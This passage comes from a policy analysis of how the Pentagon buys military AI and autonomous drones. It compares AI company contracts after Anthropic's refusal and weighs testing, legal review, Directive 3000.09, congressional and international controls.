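OpenAI published part of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Google's terms are known from press reports, including eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the Pentagon had given Congress almost no details of its agreements with the eight companies (Warren 2026).

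| Company | Permission | Limits on surveillance and weapons | Control over safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the dispute | Uses that its policy allowed | No mass surveillance of Americans and no lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic could not see or block what the military did |
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | No deliberate surveillance of Americans; no independent control of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own safety software |
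| Google | "All lawful use" | The model "should not be used" for either without appropriate human oversight | Google has no veto and adjusts its filters at the government's request |
| The other six | "Lawful operational use" | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

OpenAI's limit on weapons adds little to the Pentagon's own rules, because it applies only where law, regulation or policy already requires human control. Warren points out that no law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive on them requires "appropriate levels of human judgment," which leaves the Pentagon wide discretion. OpenAI replies that its contract holds the Pentagon to today's rules even if they later change. But in the published text, only the directive has a date, and the clause about human control refers to policy in general.

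OpenAI's other argument is stronger. OpenAI says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, while its agreement covers only models in its own cloud, where it can also check for prohibited uses. Lin found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, so Anthropic could not keep its models off weapons in this way or check for prohibited uses. A company that can't see how a customer uses its product has to rely on the customer to keep its promise. But a cloud model could still help choose targets for a weapon that finds its own way to them, so OpenAI's arrangement doesn't keep AI out of every important decision.

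Google's wording is weaker still. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called it "aspirational language with no legal restrictions," according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google withdrew from Maven after a protest in 2018, but this time it signed a classified deal even though more than 600 employees had asked it not to. After an ethics review, however, it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms (Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*). Employees and ethics staff may therefore have more influence over a specific weapon than over a general model that the company already sells to everybody.

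### What the refusal changed

The refusal caused considerable disruption and delay for the Pentagon. The Pentagon found another company that would sign in less than a day, but replacing the software took about seven months. Michael said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily turn on another model in a classified system. In early March, officials ordered Claude's removal within 180 days, or by early September. They had moved about 90 percent of the classified work by that deadline, according to 吳 (2026), in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, a Taiwanese report based on the BBC's reporting. The military kept using Claude until early October, including in operations against Iran.

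Much of that cost came from the Pentagon's response to the refusal. The Pentagon could have kept using Claude on the terms under which it had worked with Anthropic for two years. Anthropic estimated that if all the penalties took effect, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and that its total 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars. Lin's orders prevented some of those losses.

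The dispute also brought public scrutiny, which may have improved OpenAI's terms with the Pentagon. The Decoder reported that users made Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's store and that OpenAI published details of its contract under pressure. On March 2, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause against deliberately tracking Americans, even with personal data bought from commercial sources. OpenAI presents this as a clarification that both sides wanted. But the original clause was much vaguer, and the new one came three days after the deal, so Anthropic's refusal probably contributed to the change.

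Anthropic's refusal did not reduce the military's use of language models. GenAI.mil had 1.3 million users by May and has since reached about 1.7 million, without Claude. There is also no evidence that the refusal prevented either of the uses Anthropic objected to. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. If that is true, Anthropic's limit on surveillance did not change what the Pentagon was going to do. If it isn't, the Pentagon can now turn to companies whose terms the public has never seen.

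This single case is an imperfect test of supplier push because by 2026 Pentagon leaders wanted language models regardless of who sold them. Several companies also make models of similar quality. A company's use policy would constrain customers more if no other firm could make the product, especially if the company could see how customers used it and a replacement would take years.

### Rules on conflicts of interest and lobbying

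Congress can make former officials wait longer before approaching their old offices, and the defense secretary can require advisers to sell their shares in companies that might benefit from their advice. Such rules could change who wins a contract, and occasionally whether one is awarded. But a company can get around the waiting period by hiring a former official to advise it behind the scenes while someone else contacts the office. A rule for people leaving government also would not cover executives the Pentagon brings in, as it does through its BOND program.

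Warren's letter shows how little outsiders can check. She asks why the Pentagon chose Reflection, a startup that had not publicly released a model, and whether any official had communicated with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives about the award. She offers no evidence of improper contact. If officials had to record such contacts and disclose them to Congress, senators wouldn't have to ask whether they had taken place.

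Congress can also expand lobbying disclosure, but disclosure alone fails the first test because a public record of a meeting doesn't change what the Army buys. Existing rules also miss much of the contact that matters, such as a free trial at a base or a retired general's call on behalf of a venture firm.

A more useful record would be a list, attached to each requirement, of any company that had given the unit a demonstration, lent it equipment or supplied wording for the request. The unit would complete the list before the service approved the request, which would take perhaps an hour. The Army suspected that Palantir had written soldiers' requests but never proved it, and a list like this would have settled many of those cases. Officers could leave things out, and a headquarters that badly wanted the product could ignore the list, so it would work best if an undeclared contact were grounds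 for reopening the competition.

### Proof of performance before purchase

If suppliers are talking the military into products it doesn't need, the most direct remedy is to make them show that the products work. Acquisition officials can require an independent test before they buy in quantity, and Congress can withhold production money until it sees the results. This control meets both criteria for leverage better than anything else on the list. It keeps bad products from reaching the troops, and switching sellers doesn't get around it, because the next seller's product has to pass too.

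How much testing is enough depends on how rare the errors need to be. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, a tester can be about 95 percent confident that

error rate < 3 ÷ *n*

so 100 trials without a mistake would suggest an error rate below 3 percent, and 300 would suggest one below 1 percent. In the Larkfield example, 31 launchers came into view in a month, so collecting 300 would take almost ten months. But the brigade has old footage, and testers could run Larkfield's software on it in a few days. They would need footage from several places and seasons, because 300 views of the same truck park are nowhere near 300 independent trials.

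Tests don't work as a control when the conditions are too easy. Helsing reported hit rates of nearly 100 percent for its HX-2 drone on test ranges, far above anything reported from the front in Ukraine. Tests also don't work when the office that wants a particular result can influence the report, as the Army's intelligence staff may have done with the 2012 report on Palantir. Test results can also go out of date quickly because AI products change so fast. Hegseth wants new commercial models available within 30 days of release, so last year's test may have been of a model no longer in use.

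Warren asked what tests the Pentagon runs to compare the accuracy of different companies' models. When it announced the May agreements, the Pentagon had cited only usage figures as evidence of success, including tens of millions of prompts. A supplier would choose the same measure, because usage can grow whether or not the answers are right.

### Making it easier to leave

A contracting officer can make a supplier easier to replace by insisting on data rights and an open interface. Data rights let the government keep and reuse its own data and everything it needs to move that data elsewhere. An open interface is a published way for other companies' software to connect. These terms have little effect on the first purchase but matter more in the fifth year, when a supplier might otherwise keep the contract only because switching has become too difficult.

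Claude's removal illustrates that difficulty. It should have been one of the easier replacements, since Palantir says its platform can work with any company's language model, but it took about seven months even with an order from the president. Replacing Palantir itself would presumably take far longer. Michael has promised that the Pentagon will never again depend on a single model, but offering eight models on one company's platform doesn't make it easier to leave that platform.

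These conditions usually fail during contract negotiations. A supplier may charge a lot for data rights, and an official with a tight budget may give them up for a lower price because someone else will deal with the consequences. The open interface may also cover only the unimportant parts of the system.

Open interfaces also make company use policies less effective. Anthropic's refusal caused delay only because Claude was hard to remove. If the Pentagon could change models in an afternoon, a company's refusal would hardly affect it. Open interfaces are therefore a better choice for people who worry that companies control the military than for people who want companies to restrain it.

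### Investors and export rules

Investors can make their money conditional on what a company sells. A pension fund could refuse to back a venture firm that invests in autonomous weapons, for example, or shareholders could write a limit into a company's charter. This would matter most to a young company that can't survive without its next round of funding. But a promising company can usually find other investors, and a fund that needs a few enormous successes has little reason to rule out a large customer. Some investors do take an interest in these limits, though it is much easier to support a company that already insists on them than to make one do so. Omidyar Network was among several investors that supported Anthropic in the appeals court, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

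Governments control exports and can stop domestic companies from promoting their products to foreign armies. This may well keep a particular product out of a particular country. It doesn't limit sales at home, and could even increase the pressure on the domestic military to buy, since a company that can't sell abroad needs more business at home. Foreign armies also have alternatives. Ukrainian forces turned to Chinese drones when American ones disappointed them, and Israel's army wrote its own targeting software. Export rules are most effective for products that few countries can make, so they are poorly suited to targeting software that a single intelligence unit can write.

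### Would these controls delay what troops need?

Supporters of faster buying can object that every extra step harms soldiers, even one meant to restrain companies. This is plainly true of some controls, such as a ban on company engineers visiting bases, which would have left the radar crews with forty false alarms a night. But a list of contacts or a clause on data rights causes very little delay, so the objection applies mainly to testing.

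Whether a test is worth the wait depends on how likely the product is to fail. Suppose that a bad product leaves a brigade without a working system for 24 months, because the money is spent and the next budget is two years away. A test takes one month and catches every bad product, after which finding a better one takes six more. If *p* is the chance that the product is bad, the brigade can expect to go without a working system for

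24*p* months with no test, and 1 + 6*p* months with one.

With a one-in-three chance of failure, that is eight months without the test and three with it, so testing gets a working system to soldiers sooner. A one-month test is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above about 6 percent, and a six-month test only if it is above one in three. The objection is therefore a good argument against slow tests and against testing products already shown to work, but not against a quick test of a new drone that has flown only in demonstrations.

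A unit already in combat may not be able to wait even a month. The Army could send it a small number of untested systems under an exception that expires after, say, 90 days, and test the system in the meantime. The company could not sell the Army any more until the system passed.

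## Which controls work if users or leaders drive demand

If demand for military AI comes from inside the armed forces, a limit on one company mostly changes who supplies them, as happened when the Pentagon replaced Anthropic. People who believe this usually want rules that bind the buyer and the user. Their argument runs like this:

1. Soldiers or their leaders want a product for reasons that don't depend on who sells it.
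2. If one supplier stops offering it, the force can buy it elsewhere or build it.
3. A limit on one supplier therefore leaves the force with much the same product.
4. The force will follow rules on what it buys and how it fights, even when they cost it an advantage.
5. Rules on buyers and users therefore have more leverage than rules on suppliers.

Whether a force can build its own AI depends on the product. Israel's Unit 8200 wrote its own targeting software, and several small Ukrainian companies make drone guidance. But with large language models, the U.S. government depends on a technology it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from," wrote Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency, for the Council on Foreign Relations. The government can still change vendors. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg,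 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 encourages closer work with AI companies that comply with the Pentagon's demands. Small Wars Journal (2026) expects the memorandum to push program managers toward several vendors at once.

A force under attack is less certain to follow a rule that denies it an advantage. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and Ukraine moved to suspend its own obligations. All six feared or were fighting Russia, which had never joined the treaty. By contrast, the armies that fought in Europe in the Second World War held large stocks of poison gas but did not use them in battle, even in defeat. Each expected the enemy to retaliate with gas, and gas was of limited use against troops with masks.

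AI guidance looks more like the mine. It works despite jamming, and Russia will presumably use it whatever Ukraine does, so Ukraine would probably abandon a flat ban after a bad month at the front. Rules that also protect the force, such as one against arming a drone before it is well past friendly lines, are more likely to last.

### The wording of the requirement

When users want a system, the earliest place to control it is the requirement, which staffs write before anyone has spent much money or grown used to a product. The requirement for launcher-spotting software in the Larkfield example allowed two false alerts an hour. That limit protects the analysts' time but doesn't cap how often the brigade fires at a fuel truck by mistake. A staff could add such a cap in one sentence, and companies would have to train and test their software to meet it.

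Users have little reason to ask for that sentence unless mistakes would hurt their own side. Since August 2025 the services have approved most of their own requirements, so nobody outside the Army would have to notice if the sentence were missing.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed writing some conditions into law in its draft of the fiscal year 2027 defense bill, according to Liang (2026), *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A system would have to let operators supervise it and intervene or stop it, fall back to manual control if something fails, and keep records of how it selected targets. These conditions would apply whoever wrote the requirement. However, they cover the system rather than the decision to approve a target, so an officer who approves each target after 20 seconds could satisfy all of them.

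### Operational testing

Congress created the Pentagon's independent testing office in 1983 because it didn't trust the services to judge weapons they wanted. The office found the Army's DCGS-A software ineffective in 2012. By law, a large weapons program can't go into full production until the office has reported on the program's operational tests. The rule doesn't cover many cheap drones and software products.

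In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46 and end its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated the services' own work and that the cut would save about $300 million a year. According to Liang, the Pentagon's 2027 request would cut the office's budget by two-thirds. But the Senate committee wants the office to make sure that autonomous systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. With half its staff, the office could do that for a few weapons a year, but probably not for every software update.

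The same bill could also move much of the testing elsewhere. It would create a robotics and autonomous systems command, whose commander would be the main operational test authority for such systems, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation. The command's testers would know drones well, but the command would also train the forces that use them and write their doctrine. Its own growth would therefore depend on the equipment it was judging.

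### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires countries that have joined the protocol to determine, before adopting any new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances." Russia, China and Ukraine are parties, but the United States and Israel are not. The Pentagon does, however, review weapons under its own policy.

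In a weapons review, a lawyer mainly asks whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering and whether troops can aim it at a specific military target. A guided drone passes easily because it is more accurate than the unguided weapon it replaces. The review therefore stops few products that soldiers want. It is also poorly suited to software, because a targeting database may not count as a weapon and no treaty specifies how much a model must change before it counts as new.

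Legal review depends on lawyers who can refuse approval. In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he didn't want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. That December, Congress moved slightly the other way by requiring the Pentagon to include legal reviews in its reports on lethal autonomous weapons.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator," as DefenseScoop (2023) reported. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

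Most such weapons also need approval from senior officials at two points, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must all approve. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition approves in place of the under secretary for research. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need."

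The Pentagon's directive sets out a review procedure rather than a ban. Breaking Defense described the 2023 revision as adding a handy flowchart but no major new limits, and one arms control expert thought it was meant to tell project managers they could go ahead. The Pentagon has disclosed very little about which weapons have gone through the review, so outsiders can't tell whether it has ever stopped one.

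The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* has two exclusions that matter a great deal for current AI. It doesn't cover systems that aren't weapons, which presumably leaves out planning software such as Maven. And a semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets that a person has chosen, doesn't normally need the senior review.

President Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews afterward. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine veteran, warned in a letter to Hegseth that a hasty rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might then close their bases to American forces (DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026)). The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version.

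Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, is less worried. He told NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. His point is fair for weapons that crash or miss, but it is less reassuring when someone aims a reliable weapon at the wrong target.

A Defense Department official also assured NOTUS that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The 2023 directive doesn't require this, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one with no human in the loop once it is active. The assurance therefore describes current practice, which leaders can change without amending the directive.

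### Rules of engagement, training and investigation

Rules of engagement are orders on when, where and against whom troops may use force. A commander can change them in a day without a manufacturer's cooperation. For example, a commander could allow AI guidance only against vehicles on a road that another sensor is watching. Such rules are usually secret, so outsiders can't judge how strict they are now. Public signals suggest they are getting looser, since Hegseth told senior officers in September 2025 that American forces would no longer fight under "stupid rules of engagement."

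Training determines whether troops can follow the rules. A soldier who has never seen the software fail won't know when to doubt it. The Senate bill would have the Pentagon study whether AI is eroding essential skills, an idea that a Democrat and a Republican proposed together.

After a strike, an investigation can change what users do next, provided that mistakes cost them something. Suppose a crew gains *b* from hitting a proper target and loses *c* for hitting a wrong one, and *p* is the chance that the target is proper. A crew that cared only about its own gain would attack when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or

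*p* > *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*)

Ukraine's points system awards 12 points for a casualty and has no known deduction for a mistake. Without a deduction, any chance of success justifies an attack in terms of points, ignoring the price of the drone. A deduction of 12 points would raise the required chance of success to 50 percent, and one of 108 points would raise it to 90 percent. If investigators found only one mistake in ten, the deduction would have to be 1,080 points to keep it at 90 percent. Real crews also have consciences and orders, but the calculation shows why a severe penalty has little effect if nobody investigates mistakes.

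American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school early in the 2026 war with Iran. NOTUS attributes the error to the school being labeled a military site, reportedly because of outdated data. A rule that someone must recheck old entries before a strike might have caught the error, whereas a test or legal review of the missile would not have.

The Senate bill would create a repository of failures and near misses, which could help find such errors before they kill anyone. The Pentagon says responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, never with the software. This gives operators a reason to be careful, but one who has only seconds per target can't check how old the data is.

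### What restrains leaders

Leaders run all the controls described so far, which weakens those controls when demand comes from the top. Effective limits on leaders therefore have to come from outside the department. Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary who ordered the Pentagon to expand Maven, can waive the autonomous weapons review. Hegseth can rewrite the directive, cut the testing office and loosen the rules of engagement. In November 2026 he issued a memo to shorten approvals for weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). On December 2, DefenseScoop reported on deadlines for setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command, which he had proposed two months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

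Congress can refuse money, forbid its use for a particular purpose, or hold some back until the Pentagon delivers a report. Control over money is its strongest power, since even a deputy secretary can't spend what Congress hasn't provided. But legislators often want more weapons than Pentagon leaders do. For fiscal year 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee recommended about $92 billion more than the discretionary request, partly for drones and defenses against them.

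Reporting duties constrain leaders less. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, which Trump signed on December 18, 2025, requires the secretary to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09 or its successor. The notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. If Congress disapproved, it would have to pass a law or cut funds to stop the waiver. Thirty days is also a long time in a modern war. At the Iran campaign's average rate of about 340 targets a day, American forces could strike some 10,000 targets before the notice was due.

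Audits come even later. The Government Accountability Office can find that a program has no clear goals, as it did with CJADC2, but it can't stop the program.

Courts mostly enforce procedure, and usually only for companies that want to bid. People harmed by strikes abroad have almost no chance in court. American missiles destroyed a Sudanese pharmaceutical factory in 1998, and its owners sued. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the dismissal of their case, ruling that the decision to strike was a political question that judges couldn't review.

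### The last two defense bills

The fiscal year 2026 act added the waiver notices but also let the Pentagon move faster. MeriTalk reports that the act made a major push to reform acquisition and created a joint drone program. Congress wanted the Pentagon to buy autonomous weapons faster and to report on them sooner, which may be reasonable but limits very little.

The Senate committee's version of the 2027 bill would go further. Besides the conditions on design and testing, it would turn the existing review of autonomous weapons into law, so that a secretary could no longer abolish it with a memo. It would also prohibit using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Most of this text came from two senior Democrats, and Republicans on the committee accepted it. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

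The House version would leave much more to the Pentagon, requiring officials only to consider many of the same issues when they update the directive. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams (2026), in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Congressional leaders were close to releasing a final text in early December (Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The choice between the two versions matters more than most of the details, because officials who only have to "consider" human control can then decide not to require it.

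### International commitments

The controls above limit how a force meets its demand for AI, but an agreement between rivals could reduce the demand itself. If American leaders want drone swarms mainly because China is building them, a credible promise by China to stop would remove much of their reason for wanting them.

A rival's promise has to be credible, which is difficult with software. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a drone that waits for a pilot's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a programmer can turn one into the other overnight. A country that can't check its rival's promise still has most of its original reason to buy.

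Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty framework that already bans blinding lasers. The talks require consensus, so one government can block a result. An expert group had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement by the end of 2026, in time for a review conference that November. In late 2025, more than 150 countries voted in the General Assembly for further work, but the United States and Russia voted against it. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force.

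The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain have produced only principles that aren't legally binding. Governments met in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present in A Coruña signed the declaration, and the United States and China were not among them. Such principles may help officials in the countries that signed write better rules of their own, but they can't do much about demand that comes from rivalry between countries that didn't sign.

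### One drone, three sources of demand

Ukrainian pilots use AI terminal guidance on small strike drones to counter jamming. Which control applies first to a purchase of this guidance depends on how the purchase began.

| | User-led | Supplier-led | Leader-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it begins | A battalion loses drones to jamming and asks for help | A company lends the battalion 50 guidance kits | The deputy secretary orders 20,000 kits within a year |
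| Which control acts first | The wording of the requirement | An independent test before purchase | Appropriations |
| How the parties can avoid it | An urgent request | More free loans | Money from another program |
| What still applies | Rules of engagement | Rules of engagement | Notice to Congress of a waiver, if the weapon needs one |

If the battalion drives demand, the requirement could specify what the drone does after it loses sight of its target, for instance that it must fly into the ground. If the company drives demand, there is no requirement yet, so a test is the first control that could stop the company. If the leader drives demand, the leader's order replaces the requirement and can set the terms of the test, so Congress is the only control left.

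Congress can use appropriations to limit purchases of aircraft carriers, but they are a poor control on cheap software because Congress may not notice such small sums. At the Ukrainian estimate of about $150 a kit, 20,000 kits would cost $3 million, in a defense bill of more than $1 trillion. American kits would probably cost more, but even at ten times the price the total would be only $30 million.

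Directive 3000.09 would treat the three cases alike, and mostly let them through. The pilot chooses the target, so the drone is semi-autonomous and skips the senior review. Suppose the company then sends an update that lets a drone find another truck if the first one drives away. The drone now selects its own target, so it needs the review, though the hardware is the same and the battalion may see only a longer list of features. (A drone on a fiber-optic cable would stay outside the directive altogether, since it excludes munitions that an operator guides by wire.)

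### When all three want it

In a real war, the battalion, the company and the deputy secretary might all want the kits at once. Suppose Congress does notice, and withholds the money for all 20,000 until the testing office reports. The company lends 2,000 more, hoping for a contract later. Units buy 6,000 with their operating funds. The true effect is

reduction = kits blocked − kits that arrive by other routes

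or 12,000 kits instead of 20,000. Two-fifths of the control has leaked away, and nobody has broken the law.

Other controls can be bypassed in the same way. If Congress bans free loans, the deputy secretary can buy the kits. If a commander forbids attacks without a radio link, a superior who wants results can reverse the order. The routes also support one another, since the battalion's urgent request gives the deputy secretary grounds to waive the senior review, and the company may have helped write that request.

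A legal condition on how the weapon behaves would be harder to offset than a limit on units, companies or leaders alone. If the law required a drone to abort when it lost the target its pilot had chosen, it would cover kits that a unit bought, a company lent or a leader ordered. The Senate's demand for a way to intervene would work less well, because a drone with a jammed link can't receive the command to stop. An automatic abort needs no link and leaves soldiers most of the kit's benefit. Legislators would still have to decide on an exception for urgent need, and in a war the battalion, the company and the deputy secretary would all have reason to ask for it. If the exception lapsed after 90 days unless Congress renewed it, they would at least have to ask again to keep it.
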